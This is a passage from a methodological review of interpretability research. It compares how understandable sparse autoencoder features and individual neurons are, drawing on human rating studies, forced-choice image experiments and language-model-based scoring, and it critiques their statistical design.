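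The study shows that a team could have included neurons with little extra work. Its 57 pairs from MLP outputs were enough to detect a difference of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. The gap between random features and "neurons" in *Sparse Feature Circuits* was about the same proportion of the scale, at 20 points out of 100. Adding one hidden MLP neuron from each layer would have given the Pythia raters five more items each, on top of 30, and could probably have revealed a gap of that size.

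### A larger study with three types of SAE

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) repeated the rating exercise with JumpReLU SAEs, comparing them with gated and TopK SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

The researchers chose 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, one for each combination of three types, three sites, three layers and three sparsity levels. The sparsity levels were as close as possible to averages of 20, 75 and 150 active features per token. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, in random order, which gave 405 ratings.

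Raters answered a harder question than in the gated study. They saw examples from the whole activation range and decided whether the feature was "mostly monosemantic", so a feature with clear top examples but muddled weaker ones was less likely to pass. All three types received similar proportions of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" ratings.

The ratings show only roughly that the types are similar, because there were just 135 for each type. Two types could differ by up to about 12 percentage points in their share of "Yes" labels through chance alone, so a real difference of that size could go unnoticed. The researchers could have paired the ratings by rater, layer and site, as in the gated study. Instead they treated the ratings as independent and calculated a separate confidence interval for each label, which made the comparison less precise than pairing would have.

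Neither study can show whether people find features easier to understand than neurons. But they make it less likely that the answer depends on which of these designs a researcher picks, at least when a person judges one feature at a time.

### Ratings with nothing to compare

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs work on attention layers. Two of the researchers together inspected 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs, excluding features that never fired in 100,000 inputs. They looked at each feature's 20 strongest examples, a random selection of weaker ones, and its effects on the model's output. They counted a feature as interpretable if it showed a clear pattern, for example one that held in all 20 of the strongest examples and throughout the weaker ones.

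They judged 80% of the features to be interpretable in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, compared with 66% in the one layer of Gemma-2B that they tested and 83% in a layer of a small two-layer model. One feature in the small model fires when "board" is likely to come next because it followed the same word earlier in the text. For example, if a passage mentions a "blackboard" and "black" appears again, the feature fires on the second "black".

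The figures for single layers are imprecise because each is based on only 30 features. The 60% for one layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%. All 12 layers together give 360 features, which puts the overall share between about 76% and 84% if the judgements are right. This larger sample is also enough to show that a higher share of features passed in the first six layers (89%) than in the last six (71%).

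Sampling error is therefore a smaller worry than how the features were rated. The raters knew that every item was an SAE feature from their own project, and because they worked together, nobody can measure how often they would have agreed independently. Kissane and colleagues expect mistakes in both directions. They may have been too confident about features that had several meanings, and may have missed abstract patterns that are hard to spot in a list of examples. Missed patterns could explain part of the drop in later layers.

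Elhage and colleagues found 35% of ordinary neurons interpretable in their blinded ratings, compared with the 80% for features here. We can't tell how much of this 45-point gap comes from the difference between neurons and features, because the studies also used different models and examined different parts of them. The standard for features was arguably stricter, but the raters for neurons worked quickly and had no information about effects on the output.

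Attention outputs don't have neurons in the sense used here, because no nonlinear function acts on each number separately. The obvious unit in the architecture is the attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention layer. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. This suggests that features are more specific than heads, but the comparison isn't independent, because the researchers used the features to judge the heads.

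### Few direct comparisons since

Human comparisons of features with MLP neurons in language models remain rare. Few, if any, studies from 2025 and 2026 had people rate both without knowing which was which.

The closest comparison is an informal one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024. The paper reports a manual inspection of 50 random features and 50 random MLP neurons, in which the neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. This comparison is more relevant than the scores in *Sparse Feature Circuits* because it used real MLP neurons from a large commercial model. However, it was not a blinded rating study, so it offers little protection against the inspectors' expectations.

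Researchers have run better-controlled comparisons on other kinds of network, using designs that would also work for a language model. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) studied two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. An immunologist, blinded to the condition, tried to interpret 20 random neurons from each model and 20 random features from each SAE. The features were easier to interpret, although nearly half of them could not be interpreted by either the expert or an automatic comparison with known biological pathways. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 students with no specialist knowledge of interpretability judge features and neurons from image models, to reduce bias from the researchers.

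Language models now do much of the rating. In *C²R* (2026), three people judged 30 features from two types of SAE, mainly to check that a language model could replace them as a judge. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a blinded rating study in which all the judges were language models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replaced ratings with a task that has a right answer. A person sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature to a similar degree, and has to pick the one that doesn't activate it. All five contain highlighted tokens, so the highlighting doesn't give the answer away. The researchers did the task themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, without knowing how strong the activations were.

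The raters were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Someone who knew the answer in 56% of cases and guessed in the rest would do equally well. Accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, but about one in seven scored below 30%, and people could hardly recognise a few of these.

Paulo and Belrose didn't test neurons. Their task requires a 32-token passage on which the unit never fires, and such passages would be extremely rare for neurons like those in Bricken and colleagues' model, which fired on more than half of all tokens on average. To use the task on neurons, a researcher would have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive, and a high threshold would hide the weak activations that reflect many neurons' other meanings.

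## Experiments in which people predict what a unit in an image network responds to

Since 2020, researchers studying image networks have given people tasks with a right answer. Most of these experiments covered only neurons or only features. One team gave people the same task for both neurons and learned directions, and its results are the most direct human evidence on how the two compare in image networks.

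### One trial of the forced-choice task

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) built the forced-choice task to test whether synthetic images help people understand a neuron.

Suppose the neuron responds to stripes. The nine strong examples on one side of the screen might show zebras and striped shirts, while the nine weak examples on the other side might show clear skies. The two new photographs in the middle, a barcode and a snowfield, come from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range. The participant picks one, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer.

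Ten people took part in the first experiment, on neurons from Inception v1. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images. Without any examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with the full set of nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't.

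These figures seem to conflict with the ratings of language models, in which the typical neuron made no sense to the rater. Part of the explanation is that participants can often succeed at the forced-choice task even when a neuron has several meanings. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to five unrelated concepts, and each example shows one of them at random. The chance that at least one of the nine strong examples shows the same concept as the right answer is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. A participant can then answer correctly by matching those two pictures alone, whereas a rater looking for a single explanation would reject the neuron.

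The task may also be too easy to separate clear neurons from typical ones. Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen neurons with neurons selected because they looked easy to interpret. Accuracy was only slightly higher for the selected neurons, and the difference was not statistically significant. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how they had done it.

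### Nine networks, old and new

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) to find out whether neurons are easier to understand in larger and newer networks, as one might expect if extra neurons reduce the need for superposition. They tested 767 neurons from nine networks, the oldest being GoogLeNet (Inception v1). The networks differed in size and design, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

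More than 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers dropped people who failed practice questions or obvious test questions, so the results come from attentive participants who understood the task.

When the examples were photographs, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT). Most of the differences between networks were not significant.

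The high accuracy depended on using extreme images. In a follow-up on two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same examples but drew the new photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and further at the 95th. Neurons that were easy to predict in the original version did not reliably stay easy. People had learned what kinds of images activate a neuron most strongly but little about the rest of its behaviour, a weakness shared by ratings based on top examples.

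The experiment also relied on the assumption that concepts line up with single neurons, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. If a newer network stores clear concepts along other directions, testing its neurons would not reveal them. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a later machine version of the task that replaces the participants with a classifier based on image similarity. This version was also used to compare networks by their neurons.

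### Neurons against learned directions

Colin and colleagues gave the forced-choice task to people for neurons and for directions in the same networks. They released the study in 2024 and revised it in 2026. They started with 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, spread over 43 layers of the first and 11 of the second. For every neuron they then found one partner direction in the same layer:

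1. They took the 300 images that activate the neuron most and recorded the whole layer's activations for them.
2. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to rebuild those activations from ten directions.
3. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. They ranked 2,900 images by how active this direction was on each, and took its strong and weak examples from the two ends. The 2,900 were the 2,500 images that activate the neuron most and the 400 that activate it least.

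Suppose that 180 of a neuron's top 300 images show cats and 120 show cars. The factorisation might find one direction for cats, another for cars, and some less clear ones. The cat direction is strongest in more of these images than any other, so it is paired with the neuron. Participants assigned the neuron see a mixture of cats and cars, while those assigned the direction see only cats.

Choosing by frequency is a reasonable compromise. A random choice among the ten could have picked a direction that captures only noise, and choosing the one that matters most to the network's output would have favoured directions over neurons, which were not selected that way. The match is still uneven, because the partner direction covers only one of the neuron's meanings, so there is less to explain. A person would need several such directions to account for everything the neuron does.

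The choice of images also complicates the comparison. The 2,900 images are under 6% of the 50,000 in the collection, and they were selected by the neuron's response. If the cat direction also responds to furry slippers but the neuron doesn't, no slippers would appear among the direction's examples, and it would look more specific to cats than it is. The selection could also have made directions look worse by leaving out the images that best illustrate them.

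The researchers recruited 481 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed the answers of the 392 who got at least five of nine practice trials right, passed at least four of five attention checks, and finished in a normal amount of time. Each person saw only neurons or only directions, so nobody could compare the two.

### Matching the categories of the examples

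The first experiment, on ResNet50, kept the original format. Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes choose correctly without understanding the neuron. In one trial, it was hard to see what the strong examples had in common, but the weak examples made it obvious that the neuron did not respond to monkeys. One of the two new photographs showed a monkey, so people could choose the other one.

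In the second experiment, the researchers therefore looked for weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones. For example, if the strong examples showed certain breeds of dog, they searched the 400 least activating images for those breeds. If they found too few, they searched for broader categories, such as dogs in general. This worked for all but one neuron, which they dropped along with its partner. They repeated the procedure on VGG16 in the third experiment.

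| Experiment | Network | Matched categories | Neurons | Directions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| 2 | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

People did better with directions than with single neurons in every comparison, and each difference was statistically significant. If participants either recognise the pattern or guess, an accuracy of 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for directions means they recognised the pattern in 52% and 70% of trials. The same calculation for VGG16 gives 54% for neurons and 63% for directions.

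The significance tests treat the participants as the sample, so they show that other people would probably get similar results on these 80 pairs, but are weaker evidence about other neurons. In a pilot study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy varied between neurons with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If that also holds here, and the two members of a pair vary independently, treating neurons as the sample gives the gap a standard error of about 2.4 points. The gap in the second experiment is still convincing by that measure, but the other two are each only about twice the standard error. All three gaps are in the same direction, which adds some support, although the first two experiments used nearly the same neurons.

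Differences between studies can be as large as the effect itself. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured 83% for ResNet-50 neurons, about four points more than the first experiment here. Colin and colleagues regard this as a successful replication, but the gap means that a score for directions from one study can't be compared with a score for neurons from another.

Matching the categories widened the gap on ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 points, possibly because the shortcut had helped people more with unclear neurons than with clear directions. However, after looking through the new trials, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly removed the problem.

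### Depth, importance and the choice of network

Participants' accuracy for directions rose with depth. The correlation between accuracy and a layer's position was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16 for directions, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for neurons. Only the two correlations for directions were significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions over neurons grows in deeper layers.

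That conclusion needs a test of the difference between the correlations, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two barely differ. A rough calculation that treats the correlations as independent gives p-values of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.34 for VGG16, so the growth with depth is plausible but not established. The experiments still extend the evidence to later layers, where networks tend to represent objects. The main comparison by Klindt and colleagues covered only an early layer.

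A direction could be easy to recognise and still play no part in the network's decisions. To check this, Colin and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributes to the network's score for a class, by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. On average, ResNet50's directions contributed about as much as its neurons, and VGG16's directions contributed slightly more. So people did not find the directions clearer merely because the directions have little effect on the network's decisions. The check is an approximation, since it extrapolates from tiny changes in activation instead of measuring what happens when a unit is switched off. It also compares only averages, so it doesn't show whether the units that matter most are the ones people understand best.

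The choice of unit also affected which network looked easier to understand. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal with neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points with directions. If this is typical, Zimmermann and colleagues may have found no progress in newer networks partly because they tested neurons.

Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, which would hide its clear concepts from anyone studying single neurons. As evidence, they measured how concentrated each direction's weights are, from 0 for weights spread evenly over all neurons to 1 for a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, these values match equal weights on about 195 and 166 neurons. Directions in both networks are therefore spread over many neurons, and the difference between the networks is modest. Rotation can also spread the weights without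 superposition, so the measure cannot establish superposition.

Comparisons with random directions and with directions from an untrained network would help to explain the result, but the experiments included neither. The untrained network matters because Klindt and colleagues found that K-means beat neurons even in a network with random weights. Splitting a neuron's top images into groups may therefore produce more coherent sets of pictures whatever the network has learned. The directions also came from a separate small factorisation for each neuron. Colin and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether people would find a single dictionary for a whole layer as clear.

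### Choosing correctly without useful examples

In a second study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately people can answer by elimination. In trials for two of the networks that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, they replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what the neuron responds to, so accuracy should have been 50%.

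Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials with 62 people, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, over 1,840 trials with 46 people. Neither 95% confidence interval includes 50%. The weak examples probably explain the extra accuracy. If they all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer. The results of Borowski and colleagues fit this explanation. Their participants scored close to 50% when they saw no examples, which suggests that the two new photographs alone don't reveal the answer. Three participants also said that the weak examples were important to their choices.

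The flaw affects comparisons between networks because elimination works better for one than for the other. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported accuracies of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative examples | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Improvement | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Improvement as a share of the maximum possible | 57.5% | 56.9% |

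Informative examples improved accuracy more for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But ViT-B/32 started from a lower baseline, so it also had more room to improve. The last row adjusts for this by dividing the improvement by the maximum possible improvement. The result is the share of trials in which people recognise the pattern, assuming that those who recognise it are always right and everyone else does as well as elimination allows. The two networks are nearly tied on this measure. All four accuracies also have margins of error of around two points, so the reversal could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the original three-point lead is no evidence that ResNet-50's neurons are clearer.

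The same doubt applies to the comparison between neurons and directions, since elimination might work better for directions. Nobody has measured this, but we can calculate how much better it would have to work to explain the gap in accuracy. If elimination succeeds 60% of the time for ResNet50's neurons in both of the earlier experiments on that network, then the 78.8% accuracy in the first experiment means that people recognised the pattern in 47% of trials. If they recognised directions equally often, elimination would have to succeed 69% of the time to produce the observed 83.5%. The same calculation gives 75% for the second experiment. Those baselines are 9 and 15 points higher than the one for neurons, while the baselines of the two networks in the control experiment differ by only about 6. Elimination could therefore explain much of the gap in the first experiment, but probably not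 all of the gap in the second.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. In both, a participant sees a synthetic image that activates a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph. In one task, the participant then clicks on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. In the other, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

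The score for a click depends on how strongly the feature activates at that point compared with the rest of the picture. A click scores 1 at the point of highest activation, 0 at the lowest, and 0.5 where the activation is average. For example, if the average activation is at the 70th percentile for the picture, a click on a point at the 85th percentile scores 0.75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

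Clicking at random would not usually give an average score of 0.5, which the researchers call the chance level. In this example, 70% of random clicks would fall below the average activation and score 0.25 on average, while the other 30% would average 0.75, giving 0.40 overall. This figure is lower for features concentrated in a smaller area. Participants also don't click at random. Someone who always clicked on the main object would score well on any feature that fires on main objects, even without understanding the feature. A control with uninformative examples, like the one the researchers ran on the forced-choice task, would show how much this habit contributes to scores.

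Descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Plausibility averages 0.19 for mismatched descriptions and images. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The study covered six vision transformers. Two had learned to classify labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images without class labels and serve many purposes. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the final layer of each. To choose features, they took 559 images from different categories and picked the three features that contributed most to the classification of each. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. They analysed about 13,400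 responses from 377 participants who had passed the quality checks. The median scores were:

| Network | Type | Clicks (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Classifier | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Classifier | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
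| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the classifier of matching size, on clicks and on both measures of the descriptions. The two tasks are very different, so their agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of either one. The habit of clicking on the main object could still have contributed to the click scores, because a network trained to name the object in a picture may well have more features that respond to it.

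Colin and colleagues also report that a network's ability is unrelated to how well people understand its features, but this is hard to establish with only six networks. The correlations between classification accuracy and people's understanding were between −0.48 and −0.60, which would usually not be statistically significant in so small a sample.

Features that fired in a small part of the picture were easier to understand. Across networks, average concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with click score and 0.99 with plausibility. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual neurons and found no reliable one. Both findings can be true because the correlations compare averages for whole networks, not the neurons within them. The new tasks may also favour concentrated features more than the forced choice does, because it is easier to point at something that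 has a definite place.

The researchers trained a second SAE on each network from a different random start and looked for close matches to the first SAE's features. Between 50% and 84% of the features had a match, which bears on the earlier question of whether there is one true dictionary. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the median click score by at most 3.3 points, and sometimes lowered it. People can evidently understand features that a second training run would not have found.

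These results don't show whether features are clearer than neurons, because participants saw no neurons in the main experiments. Colin and colleagues used SAEs on the assumption that neurons are often polysemantic. An appendix mentions a pilot with 80 "neurons" from DINOv2 that had an average score of 0.56, well below the 0.71 for DINOv2 in the table. These scores are not a reliable comparison of neurons with features. The main text refers to 80 features in the pilot, so the units may not have been neurons, and the pilot reports a mean while the table reports a median. Adding neurons to the clicking task would be simple and would avoid the elimination problem that casts doubt on the forced-choice results.

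### When people feel they understand

People's confidence in their understanding did not reliably match how well they did. DINOv2 received the highest average confidence rating of the six networks, but it ranked last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across networks, confidence correlated only weakly with the two description scores (0.34 and 0.30).

This is a reason for caution about rating studies, which often measure only the rater's sense of having understood. If people can feel most confident about the network whose features they locate worst, a higher average rating for one kind of unit might not mean that people can predict it better. The problem seems less serious within a single task. Zimmermann and colleagues found that confident answers were more often right for almost all of their networks when the examples were photographs, but for two networks at most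 when they were synthetic images.

Chiaburu and colleagues ran a small experiment that tested separately whether people could name a feature and whether they could predict its activation. They chose two SAE features, one for bare branches and one for water, from a network that had processed photographs of birds. Participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with the feature's activation in each square marked as low, medium or high. They wrote down what they thought the feature was, then predicted the level in every square of ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five random ones.

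The researchers excluded 5 of the 21 participants because their descriptions were missing or too vague. Most of the remaining 16 identified branches and water. They did less well at predicting levels, with an average correlation with the true levels of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The correlations for water varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Some of the new photographs did not activate the feature at all. Only 7 participants recognised this for all or nearly all of those photographs, and they had also written the more detailed descriptions.

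A rater who saw only the five marked photographs could reasonably have given both features a high score, since anyone can name "branches" and "water". The predictions show that a person can know the correct name for a feature and still be unsure where it will fire and how strongly. A forced choice between a photograph full of branches and one with none would not have revealed this either, because a person can answer it from the name alone.

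The experiment tested only two features, too few to tell us much about SAE features in general, and again nobody made predictions for neurons. Both features were among the most active in the dictionary and have simple names, so less obvious ones would probably be harder to predict. Participants took 25 minutes on average to test both. At that rate, one person would need more than 2,500 hours to test all 12,288 features in the dictionary.

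## Scores given by language models, and how far they agree with people

The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has about 34 million features, far more than people could rate. Researchers therefore use language models to describe units and to score the descriptions. These scores are useful here only if they agree with people's judgements of how understandable the units are.

### How a language model scores a unit

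Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). A language model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the unit fires on each token of some new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers call this scoring method simulation.

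Suppose the model has described two units as "names of months". One is a feature that fires on months and, weakly, on the verb "may". The other is a neuron that does the same but also fires on question marks. On the text "We may meet in May?", the numbers might be:

| Token | Predicted | Feature | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| may | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
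| May | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| ? | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The predictions correlate at 0.94 with the feature's activations and 0.61 with the neuron's. Some researchers correlate the ranks of the activations instead, which gives 0.77 and 0.57. If the description had been "names of months, and question marks", the ordinary correlation for the neuron would have been 0.96. A unit with two meanings can therefore score well if the description lists both, whereas the human rubric described earlier rewarded a single specific meaning.

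Simulation is expensive because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper tests that need only a yes or no. In detection, the model predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features by fuzzing with the language model Llama 70B costs $676, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation.

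### Comparisons of features with neurons

In addition to the blinded human ratings, Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2 to score units in their one-layer model by simulation. They showed Claude 49 examples per unit, including weak activations, random text, and the unit's strongest tokens in contexts where it might not fire. Claude wrote a description of the unit, then used it to predict activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Features scored clearly higher than neurons, in agreement with the human rater.

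The size of that advantage depends on how often the unit fires in the test examples. Half of the examples came from across the unit's activation range, but a typical feature fires on fewer than one token in a thousand. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match ordinary text, the scores of many features fell to near zero, while those of neurons changed less.

Suppose, for example, that a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and a description finds every case but also gives a false alarm on one token in 1,000. False alarms then outnumber real activations ten to one, and the correlation between predicted and real activations is only about 0.3. With the same rate of false alarms, the correlation for a neuron that fires on a tenth of tokens would be about 0.99. A person who wants to know what a feature is for may not mind the false alarms, but someone using the description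 to predict the feature on ordinary text would usually be wrong when they expected it to fire.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether descriptions predict a unit's effect on the output. They gave Claude a description and 100 tokens, half random and half drawn from those whose scores the unit raises most, and used it to predict which tokens were likely to come next when the unit fires. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The median neuron scored only 53%, so a minority of neurons with clear effects must have pulled up the average.

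This check is not fully independent, because Claude wrote each unit's description after seeing the ten tokens that the unit promotes most. The researchers left those ten out of the test, but the next fifty are often similar to them. A high score may partly reflect that a unit promotes a coherent set of tokens, whether or not those tokens fit the text that activates it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* repeated the simulation on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. On average, 100 random features from the residual stream again scored significantly higher than 100 random MLP neurons. Opus also rated how well each description fitted text that activates the unit, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the activating text). It rated features as more specific than neurons from the previous layer. The paper shows both results as charts without giving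 averages, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Both results agree with the researchers' own inspection of 50 units of each kind.

For 82% of the features the researchers sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activations, so most of these features did not simply duplicate a neuron. To check whether neurons score badly only because they fire too often, Paulo and colleagues also treated all but the most active neurons on each token as silent. This raised the neurons' scores, but SAE features still scored much higher.

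Ordinary neurons do poorly on such tests even when features aren't part of the comparison. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a version of detection where guessing gives a score of 0.5. Neurons from conventionally trained models scored between 0.565 and 0.667, while neurons from a model trained with sparse neurons scored 0.866.

### Two comparisons that are harder to interpret

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, report one of the largest gaps between features and neurons. They studied how Google's Gemma 2 models store facts such as "the capital of Flanders is Brussels". Features from the residual stream after the MLP had an average score of about 0.6, roughly four times that of neurons. They also compared SAE features with other directions, a comparison most studies leave out. In the 9-billion-parameter model, SAE features scored about 0.64, twice as high as directions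 from independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. PCA and random directions scored lower still.

Each score, however, is a correlation over only six samples, three that activate the unit strongly and three chosen at random. With so few samples, even a correlation of 0.8 could arise by chance. Averaging over many units removes most of that noise, but the design still favours sparse features. A sparse feature is probably inactive on the random samples, so the judge only has to sort the six into two groups, whereas a neuron may be active to some degree on all of them. The neurons were also atypical, because the researchers had selected them for their influence on the model's answers to factual questions.

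In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) used texts with known labels, such as news topics or parts of speech, rather than a language model as a judge. They measured how far a unit's activations for one label overlap with its activations for the others. Their separability score is 0 if the unit responds identically to every label and 1 if the responses never overlap. Across five datasets, the units of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.31 to 0.41. The features of an SAE with about 16,000 features averaged 0.43 to 0.65, and those of one with about 65,000 averaged 0.45 to 0.71.

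These scores are weaker evidence of human understanding than they appear. A unit that always outputs 1 for sport, 2 for business and 3 for science would get a perfect score, although it responds to three topics. Fereidouni and colleagues also give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall under a single label. A feature that fires only once in the dataset automatically meets that condition, so rare features can raise the average even if nobody can understand them. The "neurons" in their study are coordinates of the model's hidden state rather than MLP neurons, and the ratings by ARENA members have the same problem.

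### A test on which neurons do better

The clearest result in favour of neurons comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. They took 1,000 random units of each kind from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions in four ways:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes new text from the description, and the researchers check whether the unit fires more strongly on it than on random text.
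- **Responsiveness:** in natural text, the unit fires more strongly where the described concept is present than where it is absent.
- **Purity:** the unit's strong activations occur only with that concept.
- **Faithfulness:** changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

| Measure | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
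| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Puri and colleagues found a group of features with low clarity but fairly high responsiveness and purity. The descriptions of these features were close to the right concept but not exact enough to produce text that activates the features. For example, one feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", but the language model described it as "belt". On this account, features are harder to describe than neurons because they are more specific. A dictionary with 65,000 features had a clarity of only 0.46, which fits this explanation, since larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features.

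Paulo and colleagues found the opposite trend: larger dictionaries scored higher. The two results may be compatible, because detection only requires a judge to pick out the right passages from unrelated text. The description "belt" is enough to pick out passages about things under people's belts, but writing a new passage that activates the feature takes a more exact description.

The neurons' lead on clarity may also be partly due to how clarity was measured. A language model wrote the text that should activate a unit, while the comparison text came from a natural dataset that includes things like computer code. A neuron that responds slightly more to tidy prose would therefore separate the two even if its description were wrong. A sparse feature would more often stay at zero on both kinds of text. Puri and colleagues could test this by swapping descriptions between units and measuring how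 much clarity remains.

The large gap in faithfulness is even less informative, because the researchers changed features much more strongly than neurons. They multiplied a neuron's current activation by various factors, which does little if the activation is near zero, but they set a feature to multiples of the highest activation they had observed.

### What happened with shuffled weights

The most serious warning about automated scores comes from Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights, mentioned earlier. They randomly shuffled the numbers within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which kept the sizes of the weights but destroyed whatever the model had learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model and scored its features in the same way.

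The shuffled model's features had a higher median simulation score than the trained model's, although human raters favoured the trained model.

The features of the shuffled model fell into two groups. Many fired on only one token, such as "span" or "file". Even a shuffled network turns the same token into a similar activation vector each time, so an SAE can find a direction for it. The description "the word 'file'" then predicts the feature's activations almost perfectly. The trained model had fewer single-token features, and they sometimes fired weakly on other tokens. The shuffled model's other features fired on a jumble of contexts and scored about as badly as the trained model's neurons.

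The human rater's preference for the trained model was partly built into the rubric. Up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether the tokens a feature promotes fit the interpretation, and in a shuffled model they never do. A perfectly clear feature for the word "file" in a shuffled model could therefore score at most 11. The output-token test had a similar safeguard, and the shuffled model's features scored 50% on it, no better than guessing.

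The simulation score correctly rates a feature that fires only on "file" as easy to understand, but it doesn't measure whether the network learned anything worth understanding. Among features not tied to a single token, the trained model's features scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored no better than neurons. So the advantage of features over neurons in the trained model does not come only from single-token features.

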